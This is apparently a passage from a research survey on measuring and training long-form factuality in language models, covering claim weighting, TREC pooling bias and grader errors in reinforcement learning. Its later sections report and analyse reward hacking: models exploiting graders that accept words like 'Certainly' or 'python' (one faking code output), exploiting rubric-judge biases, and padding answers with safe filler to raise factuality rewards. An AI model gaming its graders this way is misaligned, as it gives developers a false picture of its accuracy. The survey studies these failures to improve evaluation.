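The flags are hard to use on their own because 45% of the original answers were flagged too. If one answer in ten had a false key fact, fewer than one flag in five would be on such an answer. Some of the other flags would still be justified, though, because GPT-4o wrote the original answers and nobody had confirmed that they were correct.

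Importance weights helped least with answers to open-ended requests such as biographies, the kind of answer long-form graders were built for. Falsifying a key fact lowered ordinary precision by 5 points and precision on vital claims by 7. Wanner and colleagues explain that a biography has no obvious key fact, since a person's occupation, achievements and birthplace could all qualify. GPT-4o labeled 39% of the claims in these answers vital, compared with 19% for questions with a single answer.

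The labels also depend on what else is in the answer. For a question about who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labeled the release year "less important" in the original answer but "okay" once the writers' names were removed. Across all single-answer questions, removing the key fact reduced the average number of vital claims only from 4.3 to 3.6. Some of the vital claims in the edited answers probably restated the missing fact, but others may have become vital because that fact was gone.

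A deeper problem is that GPT-4o selected which fact to remove or falsify and later labeled which claims were vital. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o's judgments of importance are fairly consistent, but not that readers share them.

### Rating each reference fact from 1 to 5

Jafari and colleagues use finer grades and apply them to the facts an answer should contain. They convert the model's two ratings of each fact, relevance (r) and centrality to the topic, or salience (s), to a scale from 0 to 1 and add them to give the fact's importance:

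importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

Here α and β set the balance between the two ratings, and Jafari and colleagues' combined score sets both to 1. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. With invented ratings for Wildes:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented John Lennon | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
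| Was national president of the immigration lawyers' association | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Taught at the Cardozo School of Law | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Opened his firm in 1960 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

An answer with the top two facts and an answer with the bottom two both have an ordinary recall of 50%, but their weighted recalls are 3.75/5.75 = 65% and 2/5.75 = 35%, respectively. A fact rated 1 on both scales has no weight, so the ratings also filter the reference list for relevance. They don't filter the answer, so a true claim about citizenship applications would still raise its precision.

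The relevance and salience ratings may be less distinct than they appear in the formula. The paper defines salience as centrality to the topic, but the prompt defines it as importance "for answering the query among all the sentences provided". The prompt's definition is close to relevance, and it makes a fact's salience rating depend on the other facts on the list, much like GPT-4o's labels for the song.

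Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and two sets of broader requests. Their tables report only ordinary recall. These results cover 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests on 38 topics. The numbers of claims are estimates from the paper's averages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.4% | 35 |
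| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 30.7% | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 32.2% | 34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 60 |

Gemini wrote over 50% more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are generally much better at precision than at recall. That is true of the other two sets, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

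The best model's precision on biographies was only 14%, while Min and colleagues had measured 58% for ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, so the retrieved documents may have covered too little.

To study importance, Jafari and colleagues measured recall on the top-rated fact, the top five, and the whole list. Models covered the top-rated facts better than the full list. This may mean that models cover the essential facts, or that the judging model rates highly the facts that language models usually mention.

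### More grades, smaller disagreements

Finer grades give assessors more to disagree about, as Parry and colleagues' study showed, but a disagreement over one grade changes the score less than a disagreement over yes or no. Suppose an answer gives the top two facts about Wildes, and a second assessor rates the relevance of his teaching at 3 instead of 4. Weighted recall rises from 65% to 68%. If the assessors had to mark each fact as vital or not, and the top two were clearly vital while his teaching was the only borderline case, the same small disagreement could change recall from 67% to 100%.

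A consistently harsh assessor may do little harm, because halving the importance of every fact leaves weighted recall unchanged. An assessor who rates nearly every fact as essential is a bigger problem, because the weights become almost equal and weighted recall is little different from a simple count of facts. GPT-4o leaned that way at TREC 2024, where it rated 72.5% of its nuggets as vital across all 301 questions.

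The case for grades is therefore stronger than the case for letting a model set them. Neither Wanner and colleagues nor Jafari and colleagues report comparing their model's ratings with those of human readers. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear where weights should come from. They tried reducing the weight steadily down the list, but rejected this as a general solution because it assumes that every claim matters strictly more than the next. Pooled votes at least have a clear meaning. For AARP, a weight of 0.9 means that nine of the ten assessors considered the fact essential.

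Votes also take little time to collect. In 2006, labeling the nuggets for 75 questions took each assessor a couple of hours. At that rate, the roughly 4,000 prompts that Chen and colleagues used for training would take each assessor a little over 100 hours, and the weights could be reused for every new answer to the same prompt. Making the lists takes far longer. Even if people only edited a model's drafts, at an hour per question, 4,000 lists would take 4,000 hours. Any fact missing from a list would still have no weight.

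## What happens to relevant facts that nobody listed?

Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a good answer, just as retrieval researchers cannot check every document for relevance. Reading half a million documents for each of 50 questions would take far too long, so assessors read a small selection and treat the rest as irrelevant. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how this affects scores.

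### How pooling works

The eighth TREC, in 1999, used a collection of about 525,000 news and government documents. To build the list of relevant ones for each of 50 questions, NIST

1. collected 129 sets of search results from 41 research teams,
2. took the top 100 documents for each question from 71 of those sets,
3. merged them into one pool per question,
4. had an assessor judge every document in the pool,
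5. treated all other documents as irrelevant.

The assessors judged 86,830 documents, or about 0.3% of the collection for each question, and found 4,728 relevant ones.

The last step can make a good new system look worse than an old one. Suppose systems A and B search for pages that answer "Who was Leon Wildes?". Both look for his name and return the same five pages in different orders, so those five pages form the pool. The assessor judges three of them relevant. A later system, C, searches by meaning and finds two useful pages outside the pool, which refer to Wildes only as "Lennon's lawyer".

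| Rank | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obituary (relevant) | Obituary (relevant) |
| 2 | History of his law firm (relevant) | Article on the Lennon case (unjudged) |
| 3 | Page about another Wildes (irrelevant) | History of deferred action (unjudged) |
| 4 | Directory of lawyers (irrelevant) | History of his law firm (relevant) |
| 5 | Magazine profile (relevant) | Magazine profile (relevant) |

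A common score for such lists is average precision, which is the precision at the rank of each relevant document, averaged over all known relevant documents. Any that the system missed count as zero.

| Average precision | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Using the pool | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87 | (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.70 |
| If the assessor had judged every page | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 5 = 0.52 | 1.00 |

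System C found every relevant page and nothing else, but it doesn't get the highest score. The pool also inflates System A's score, because the two relevant pages that System A missed don't count against it.

### When the pool is too small

In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) examined the early TREC collections for both problems. He concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable, but that recall was overestimated because assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents.

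His test simulates scoring a system after the pool has been built without it. It takes a system that did contribute, removes the relevant documents that no other system found, and scores the system again. On average, scores changed by 2.2% for the third TREC and 0.5% for the fifth. Using a different assessor can change scores by as much. According to NIST, the comparisons held up partly because the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, although they were concentrated in certain questions.

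Pooling turned out to be harder with larger collections. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, studied a 2005 TREC collection of about a million news articles. The pools combined the top 55 documents for each question from 50 sets of results. Most systems relied heavily on the words of the question, but one built its searches from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same questions in an older collection. It added 2,750 documents to the pools, including 405 relevant ones that no other system had contributed. Its average precision was 0.266, but would have been 0.202 if it had not contributed to the pools.

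This happens because search systems put documents containing the question's words first. A larger collection has more such documents, and they fill the pool before other kinds of relevant documents can enter it. On average, a word from the question's title appeared in 59% of the relevant documents in the older collection and 72% in the new one, which was twice the size.

For two collections of 25 million web pages, the figure was about 90%. Buckley and colleagues suspected the same bias there but had only circumstantial evidence. A much smaller web collection with no sign of missing documents had reached 85%, so web pages may simply repeat such words more often. Zobel's test couldn't settle the question, because it detects a bias only if at least one contributing system doesn't share it.

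Unlisted documents can only lower a new system's score, so Buckley and colleagues argue that published improvements on these collections remain valid. But researchers may abandon a good new method because it seems not to help. According to slides from NIST, "bias is much worse than incompleteness", and a small fair set of judgments is better than a large one that may be biased.

### A score that ignores unjudged documents

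Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a score called bpref, which uses only the documents that someone has judged. If R is the number of known relevant documents, then

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

The sum covers the known relevant documents that the system found. For each one, n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that the system ranked above it, up to a maximum of R.

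In the Wildes example, R is 3. System A has two irrelevant pages above the magazine profile, so its bpref is (1 + 1 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.78. System C has no pages judged irrelevant and scores 1.00. The better system now wins, but it would also have scored 1.00 if its two unjudged pages had been irrelevant.

Buckley and Voorhees tested a variant of bpref by discarding judgments at random from three TREC collections. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking based on all the judgments. The correlation (Kendall's tau) stayed above 0.9 until only half of the judgments were left in the noisiest collection, and until only a quarter were left in the 1999 collection. Rankings based on average precision changed after fewer judgments were discarded.

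Random gaps are easier to handle, though, because they affect all systems alike, while the gaps left by a pool depend on which systems contributed to it. Buckley and Voorhees acknowledged that a very novel system might find more irrelevant documents outside the pool, and that they couldn't yet say whether bpref would score it fairly. Agreement between bpref and average precision doesn't show that a pool is fair. The two scores ranked systems almost identically on the web collections, even though Buckley and colleagues later concluded that the judgments were probably biased.

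Another approach is to fill in the missing judgments automatically. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues call pooling "inherently biased" against systems that didn't contribute to the pool, and explore ways to build an unbiased set of judgments from the biased one.

### Are old collections fair to neural systems?

Neural search systems use language models to match meanings as well as words, so older pools may lack the documents they find. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues simulated this with results from TREC 2019 in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020). They built pools from the top ten results of either half the traditional systems or half the neural ones, then ranked the remaining systems and compared that ranking with the one based on all systems' results.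 The table gives the average tau for nDCG.

| Task | Pool built from | Traditional systems | Neural systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Traditional systems | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Documents | Neural systems | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Passages | Traditional systems | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Passages | Neural systems | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Pools built from traditional systems were worst at ranking neural systems. For a score that depends only on the first relevant result, tau was close to zero. But the traditional pools drew on far fewer systems, with only 11 entries for each task compared with 26 or 27 neural ones. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more entries, and more varied ones, might have made these pools more reliable.

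Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested the 1999 TREC collection. They ran three neural systems and two keyword systems on it and pooled the top 50 results with those of 52 original entries that had never contributed to a pool. TREC assessors then judged the 3,842 pooled documents that nobody had judged before and found only 158 relevant. Adding them barely changed the ranking of all 134 entries by average precision, with a Kendall's tau of 0.993 between the old and new rankings.

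Results for single questions were less stable. On one question, assessors found four relevant documents beyond the 28 already known, and a neural system rose 53 places in the ranking, although its score stayed close to zero.

The 1999 collection is a favorable case because it is small by today's standards and its pools are deep. Some of the original teams also searched by hand, which added 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic system had added. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents, the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of them. The ranking still had a tau of 0.98 with the original, even though more than a fifth of the known relevant documents were gone. Two of the neural systems scored below plain keyword search, so stronger ones might have found more. Voorhees and colleagues consider it unlikely that any system would find enough to change its score much.

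Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured the bias with current systems. They compared 11 systems from six families, five built on different embedding models and one on keyword search. GPT-4.1 judged the top 100 results from every system. The researchers then left out one family at a time and treated documents found only by that family as irrelevant.

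| Dataset | Pairs of systems that swapped order | Largest loss in nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (web queries) | 0 | 0.008 |

Nelson and colleagues' remedy is to have the model judge every new document that a new system finds. About 766,000 judgments for a news search product cost roughly $800. They report that this removed all 19 ranking errors. That was inevitable because they counted errors against a ranking for which the model had judged everything. Judging every document doesn't make the model's judgments correct. The model put 78% to 91% of pairs of systems, ranked by nDCG, in the same order as human judgments did.

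These results are compatible, because a pool can stay fair for decades if it is deep and comes from varied systems, but can be unfair to the next new design if it is shallow and comes from a few similar ones. AI factuality graders usually have no pool of documents, but they also depend on lists and sources that somebody chose in advance.

### The models under test set the target

Researchers often set K, the target in F1@K, to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so the target depends on which models they include, much as a pool depends on which systems contributed to it. Amatya and colleagues calculated K from five different groups of models and applied each value to the same biographies. The last two columns show average F1@K for the model without factuality training and for the one trained with Chen and colleagues' method.

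| Group that set K | K | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, five of which gave very short answers | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

Changing K lowered the untrained model's score by 0.111, even though its answers stayed the same. At any single K, the two models differed by at most 0.032. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same K.

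As with pools, the ranking was steadier than the scores. All six models in this test kept the same order at every K, but changing K could affect whether a small difference was significant. In their main comparison, Amatya and colleagues found only one significant gain in F1@K over the untrained model, for biographies after filtering out irrelevant claims. Adding that trained model to the group that determined K raised the median from 20 to 23, and the gain was no longer significant. They kept K at 20 so that one model wouldn't change the other models' scores.

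The order can also reverse if answers differ more in length. Suppose a short biography has five claims, all supported, and a long one has 20 claims, of which 15 are supported:

| Answer | Precision | F1@K (K = 5) | F1@K (K = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Long | 75% | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Neither value of K measures how much a reader wants to know. A single K for all biographies also doesn't account for how much is known about each person. If only ten facts about a person are on record, an answer that gives all ten has a recall of 50% when K is 20, and the model can raise that score only by adding true claims about something else.

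### A true claim without evidence counts as an error

Any source a grader searches for evidence also works like a pool, because a true claim missing from it lowers precision as much as a false one.

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice of source matters by checking claims from about 490 biographies per model against web search results, then against the Wikipedia article on each person. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all of those that Wikipedia did. The untrained model's precision fell from 35% with web evidence to 14% with Wikipedia. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, one of them significantly.

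Some of the lost claims may have been in Wikipedia. The checker received only short passages that a keyword search had picked from each article, so it could have missed facts stated elsewhere in the article.

Graders can also reject claims that their evidence supports. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 claims, the two annotators judged whether the web results supported each claim. Where they agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The annotators used only the evidence they were shown, so these wrong rejections don't include true claims for which the search found nothing.

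A grader could borrow the idea behind bpref and leave inconclusive claims out of the total. The first Wildes biography had one such claim, about Beatles records, so its precision would rise from 5/10 to 5/9, or 56%. But bpref's weakness would carry over, because a model could invent any number of uncheckable details without losing precision.

### Facts missing from the reference list

A list of reference facts most closely resembles TREC's list of relevant documents. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) measures recall against such lists. For the QAMPARI dataset, the lists come from Wikipedia tables and databases of facts, and average 13 items per question. For ExpertQA, Ardestani and colleagues took claims from existing answers and kept only those rated at least "a bit relevant" and "probably correct".

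The first kind of list can't include a fact that is missing from Wikipedia's tables or the databases, and the second can't include one that the existing answer left out. Jafari and colleagues' lists similarly depend on which documents their search retrieves. NIST pooled its nuggets mostly from the competing systems' own answers.

Suppose a list for Wildes has four facts: he worked on the Lennon case, was president of the lawyers' association, taught, and opened his firm. It leaves out that he discovered the practice behind deferred action and that he worked for a refugee aid society. Answer X gives the first three listed facts, while Answer Y gives the first two and both unlisted ones.

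| Recall | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Using the list of four | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Using all six facts | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% |

Answer Y loses for the same reason as System C, and importance weights wouldn't help.

The comparison with pooling does not hold for precision, because a document outside the pool counts against the system that found it, while SAFE and VeriScore search for evidence on each new claim. If Answer Y mentions deferred action and the search finds a source, the claim counts as supported even if no earlier model made it. Checking each claim this way is similar to Nelson and colleagues' remedy of judging each new document as it appears.

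If an answer and the reference list both leave out deferred action, graders have no claim to check, and the score doesn't reflect the omission. Researchers could add new supported facts to the list whenever they appear in an answer, then rescore the earlier answers. They would still miss any fact that appears in neither the answers nor the source documents.

Zobel's test could help show how serious the problem is. For a list compiled from several models' answers, researchers could remove the facts that only one model contributed and see how far that model's recall falls. A large drop would suggest the list is unfair to models that didn't help build it. As with documents, a small drop would be reassuring only if the models were varied.

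### Why common knowledge may have an advantage

These gaps probably favor common knowledge over rare but useful facts. A fact that appears on thousands of pages is easy to support with evidence and likely to enter any reference list, while one that appears in a single obituary can easily go unsupported and unlisted. F1@K doesn't correct this, because both facts count equally toward K.

Suppose S of an answer's N claims are supported, and the model adds a claim that the grader will label as supported with probability q. Expected precision changes from S/N to (S + q)/(N + 1), which is higher only if q is greater than S/N. For the first Wildes biography, S/N is 5/10. Adding that Lennon was a Beatle, with a q of perhaps 0.95, would raise expected precision to 54%. Adding a true fact about Wildes's early career, with a q of perhaps 0.4, would lower it to 49%, even though readers would learn more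 about him.

This advantage for common knowledge is inferred from how the scores work. Amatya and colleagues' Wikipedia comparison fits it, but they measured how many claims lost support without measuring how widely known those claims were. Models may also make more mistakes about obscure facts, in which case some of the penalty would be deserved. To separate the two effects, researchers could take claims that people have confirmed, group them by how many sources mention them, and compare how often a grader accepts the claims in each group.

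## How do relevance errors change what a model is trained to do?

The ranking of search systems barely changes when a different assessor judges relevance, because each system's scores are averaged over many questions before the systems are compared. In training, each relevance judgment changes the model instead of only measuring it. Training compares a few answers to one question and reinforces the best-scored ones before moving on to the next. Errors can still average out over thousands of questions, but only if they don't keep favoring the same kind of answer.

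### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model writes four answers, A to D, to "Who is Leon Wildes?", and a grader with perfect relevance judgments would give them rewards of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Answer D, the worst, is padded with facts about immigration law. Training depends on how far each reward is from the group's average, here 0.45. The table shows these differences without errors and with three kinds of error.

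| Error | A | B | C | D (padded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Shared: every reward is 0.10 too low | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Random: A is 0.10 too low and B 0.10 too high | +0.05 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Tied to padding: D is 0.40 too high | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The shared error cancels because it lowers the average by the same amount as each reward. If a harsh assessor halved every reward instead, each reward's difference from the average would halve too and training would slow down, unless the method also divided by the spread of the rewards.

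A random error in judging relevance may put the worse answer ahead on one question, but it is just as likely to favor the better answer on the next. A language model grader's poor agreement with people on single questions therefore needn't ruin training. An error that favors padded answers is more harmful because it recurs whenever one of the answers is padded, and each time it makes padding more likely.

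### Random errors mostly slow learning

The theory is simplest for a grader that either accepts or rejects a whole answer. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of random errors depends on one number:

J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted

J measures how accurate a grader is, from 0 for one that guesses to 1 for a perfect one. In a mathematical model of training, grading errors slow training but don't change its end point as long as J is above 0. At 0 the AI being trained drifts, and below 0 it gets worse. Experiments on Python programming tasks also showed training switch from improving the AI to making it worse at 0.

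Amatya and colleagues' relevance filter would score well on this measure. If it removes 15 of every 100 claims, their audit implies that it keeps about 93% of relevant claims and 9% of irrelevant ones, so J is 0.84. Random errors at those rates would weaken the training signal by only about a sixth. The comparison is rough because the filter judges single claims and its errors may not be random.

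Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, although they lower final accuracy when training time is limited. In one experiment they describe, Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of math questions. Their Qwen model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

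*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports similar tests on programming problems. Reversing the test results for all answers to a question 30% of the time lowered the trained model's score from about 89% to 87%. Reversing a whole group of answers still separates right answers from wrong ones, but rewards the wrong ones. With 70% of groups correct and 30% reversed, the two partly cancel, leaving 40% of the signal on average. Errors on individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it to 89.1%. Relevance errors are more like errors on individual answers, since the four answers to a question usually contain different claims.

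Wrong reference answers are a different problem because they mislead the grader in the same way about every answer to a question. A list of vital facts that leaves out the Lennon case would have a similar effect. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that accuracy on math problems falls steadily as the share of wrong references rises, with no safe level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), however, finds that results stay close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of references are wrong.

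Gupta and Joshi attribute most such conflicts to differences in the kind of error, but that doesn't explain this one, because both papers used a model's own wrong answers as the false references. Part of the disagreement may be about how large a loss matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in the more pessimistic study, the loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong.

Developers who know how common random errors are can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses held-out data to estimate the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, then adjusts training accordingly. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

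### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with errors tied to a feature of the answer. The researchers trained models on arithmetic with four answers per question, and made the grader accept any answer that contained a certain word, even if the result was wrong. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved on a single try.

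| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models did more than insert the word into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and mostly went on to reason correctly, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and the models stopped improving. With "python", they wrote something that looked like computer code and made up its output.

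Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the feature appeared before training and whether answers with it were better or worse than the others. When answers with the feature were worse, common features led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear because correct answers without them earned more reward. One model never wrote "python" during training, so the grader's error with that word had no effect on it. The error also has to be fairly consistent for a model to learn to exploit it, and the model didn't do so when the grader accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time.

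*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also starts from how often a model already produces a rewarded feature. A feature that appears in a few percent of answers can earn about one undeserved reward per training step, or about 300 over a short run. A model began exploiting a deliberately flawed judge after roughly that many. Filler is much more common. Amatya and colleagues found it in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that still produced them. If models pad mainly when they know little about the subject, padded answers will also tend to be worse, and Egashira and colleagues found that combination more dangerous in their experiments.

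Wrong rejections can also change what a model learns. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Its accuracy recovered because a sum is equally correct in either language. A model trained with a relevance filter that always rejected background explanations would learn to leave them out, and a reader who needed to know what deferred action is would be worse off.

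Using several judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges share a doubt, the trained model refuses to answer, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't fix the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.

### When does padding pay?

Whether a model would learn to pad depends on how often filler gets through the relevance filter. None of these studies calculates how often is too often, but the answer follows from the main term of Chen and colleagues' reward:

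reward = S / (T + 1)

S is the number of credited claims and T is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. Let q be the chance that a filler claim passes the filter, and assume for now that filler is always true and that the grader always finds evidence for it.

If the grader drops rejected claims, a filler claim that fails the filter changes nothing, while one that passes raises both S and T by 1. The expected gain is

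q × (T + 1 − S) / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

S can't be larger than T, so the gain is positive for any q above zero.

If the grader counts rejected claims as failures, T rises by 1 either way. As with precision, the extra claim then pays only if its chance of credit is higher than the current score:

q > S / (T + 1)

The first Wildes biography had 5 supported claims out of 10, so its threshold is 5/11, or 0.455. The next table shows how its reward changes if the average number of filler claims is counted as relevant.

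| Filler claims added | Dropped, q = 0.1 | Dropped, q = 0.6 | Failures, q = 0.1 | Failures, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

If the grader drops the claims its relevance filter rejects, a model can still raise its reward by padding, even when the filter catches 90% of filler. It has to write more, since fifty filler claims add as much to the reward as five would without a filter. If rejected claims count as failures instead, padding usually lowers the reward, and it can never raise the reward above q, the share of filler that passes the filter.

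By a rough estimate from the audit, Amatya and colleagues' filter would let through 3% to 9% of irrelevant claims, so its q is far below 0.455. Chen and colleagues' grader doesn't filter individual claims, so its q is close to 1.

The threshold is also higher for better answers. It is 0.82 when 9 of 10 claims are supported and 0.18 when 2 of 10 are. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on questions the model answers least accurately. The real answer about Wildes that Chen and colleagues describe fits this pattern.

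### Filler against an uncertain fact

A model can also add another claim about Wildes himself. If such a claim is true with probability 0.6 and the filter keeps it with probability 0.9, its chance of earning credit is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This is above 0.455, so adding the claim raises the expected score when rejected claims count as failures. But filler that passes 60% of the time raises it more, even though it contains no information about Wildes.

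Filler compares even better if the grader drops rejected claims, because rejected filler then doesn't lower the score, while a false claim about Wildes usually passes the relevance filter and lowers precision. In this example, filler is the better choice if it passes the filter more than 24% of the time.

An overly strict filter, like the one in the audit, can instead train a model to leave out on-topic claims. If the filter kept only 75% of such claims, the claim about Wildes would have a 0.45 chance of credit, just below the threshold. When rejected claims count as failures, training would then discourage the model from including it.

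### If the assumptions fail

Filler isn't always true, and searches don't always find evidence for it. If filler has a chance f of being supported, a grader that counts rejected claims as failures rewards padding when f × q exceeds S / (T + 1). A grader that drops rejected claims rewards padding when f alone exceeds that score, however good the filter is. Well-known facts would usually meet that condition.

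The calculation also assumes that filler takes no space from other claims. Under a length limit, filler may replace an on-topic claim, and it then raises the expected reward only if it adds more than that claim would have. A bonus for detail in the reward lowers the threshold, while a penalty for length or a separate judgment of relevance raises it.

The least realistic assumption is that q, the share of filler that passes as relevant, stays the same. Suppose half of a model's filler is off topic and passes 10% of the time, while the other half is loosely related and passes 80% of the time. On average 45% passes, so padding seems not to raise the model's score. But the loosely related half does raise it, and training would make that kind more common until it was most of what the model added. A q measured before training can therefore be too low, and someone would have to remeasure it on the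 model's new answers during training.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small study of math training, similarly distinguishes a grader that is only unreliable, which slows a model's learning, from one that measures the wrong thing, which trains the model to do something else.

### Has anyone tested relevance errors?

None of the experiments above set a relevance filter's error rate and then trained a model with that filter. Most of the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed concern mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and relevance hardly matters. They also point out that there is a theory of random errors but not yet one of errors that a model can exploit.

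Judges that score answers against a rubric are a closer comparison. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for adding known biases to such a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this type in which models learned to exploit six of eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that judges make without any added bias. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they checked how many of the judge's newly credited rubric points were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

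| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's rising share shows why an error rate measured before training can mislead. About a fifth of all the wrong credits came from judges that checked only whether the answer was on the right broad topic, not whether it made the specific point. This is the old confusion between topical relevance and usefulness, and here it is part of the reward. But the two judges differed in many ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of relevance errors.

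The strong judge didn't solve the problem either. When the panel's models compared medical answers without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers 1.10 points lower for relevance than the original model's on a seven-point scale. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded what an answer included much more than they penalized what it should have left out. Applying such a rubric more accurately doesn't correct that imbalance.

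Amatya and colleagues did not vary the relevance judge's error rate, but they trained a model twice with Chen and colleagues' reward, once with the term that judges the relevance and quality of the whole answer and once without it. The two models' long-form scores differed by less than two points. The term can add at most 0.1 to the reward and added about 0.03 on average, so even a perfect judge would have had little influence. One answer discussed garden designers in general instead of the one the user had named. It scored 0.93 on the factual term and zero on the relevance term. The runs were also about a tenth as long as the original training, which may have been too short for a difference to appear.

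## Do models learn to pad answers with safe content?

The main evidence that a factuality reward can teach a model to pad comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained about ten times as long as Amatya and colleagues and tried several versions of the same reward.

### Chen and colleagues' reward, term by term

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and they fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each one. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions, using this reward:

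reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is the precision term from the previous section, where S of the answer's T claims are supported. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim add less than the one before. Chen and colleagues call the third the relevance term. Its W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

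The second term is meant to discourage very short answers, and the third to discourage true but off-topic statements. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in response to every question. The answer about Leon Wildes that turned into an account of immigration law was a real but milder case.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

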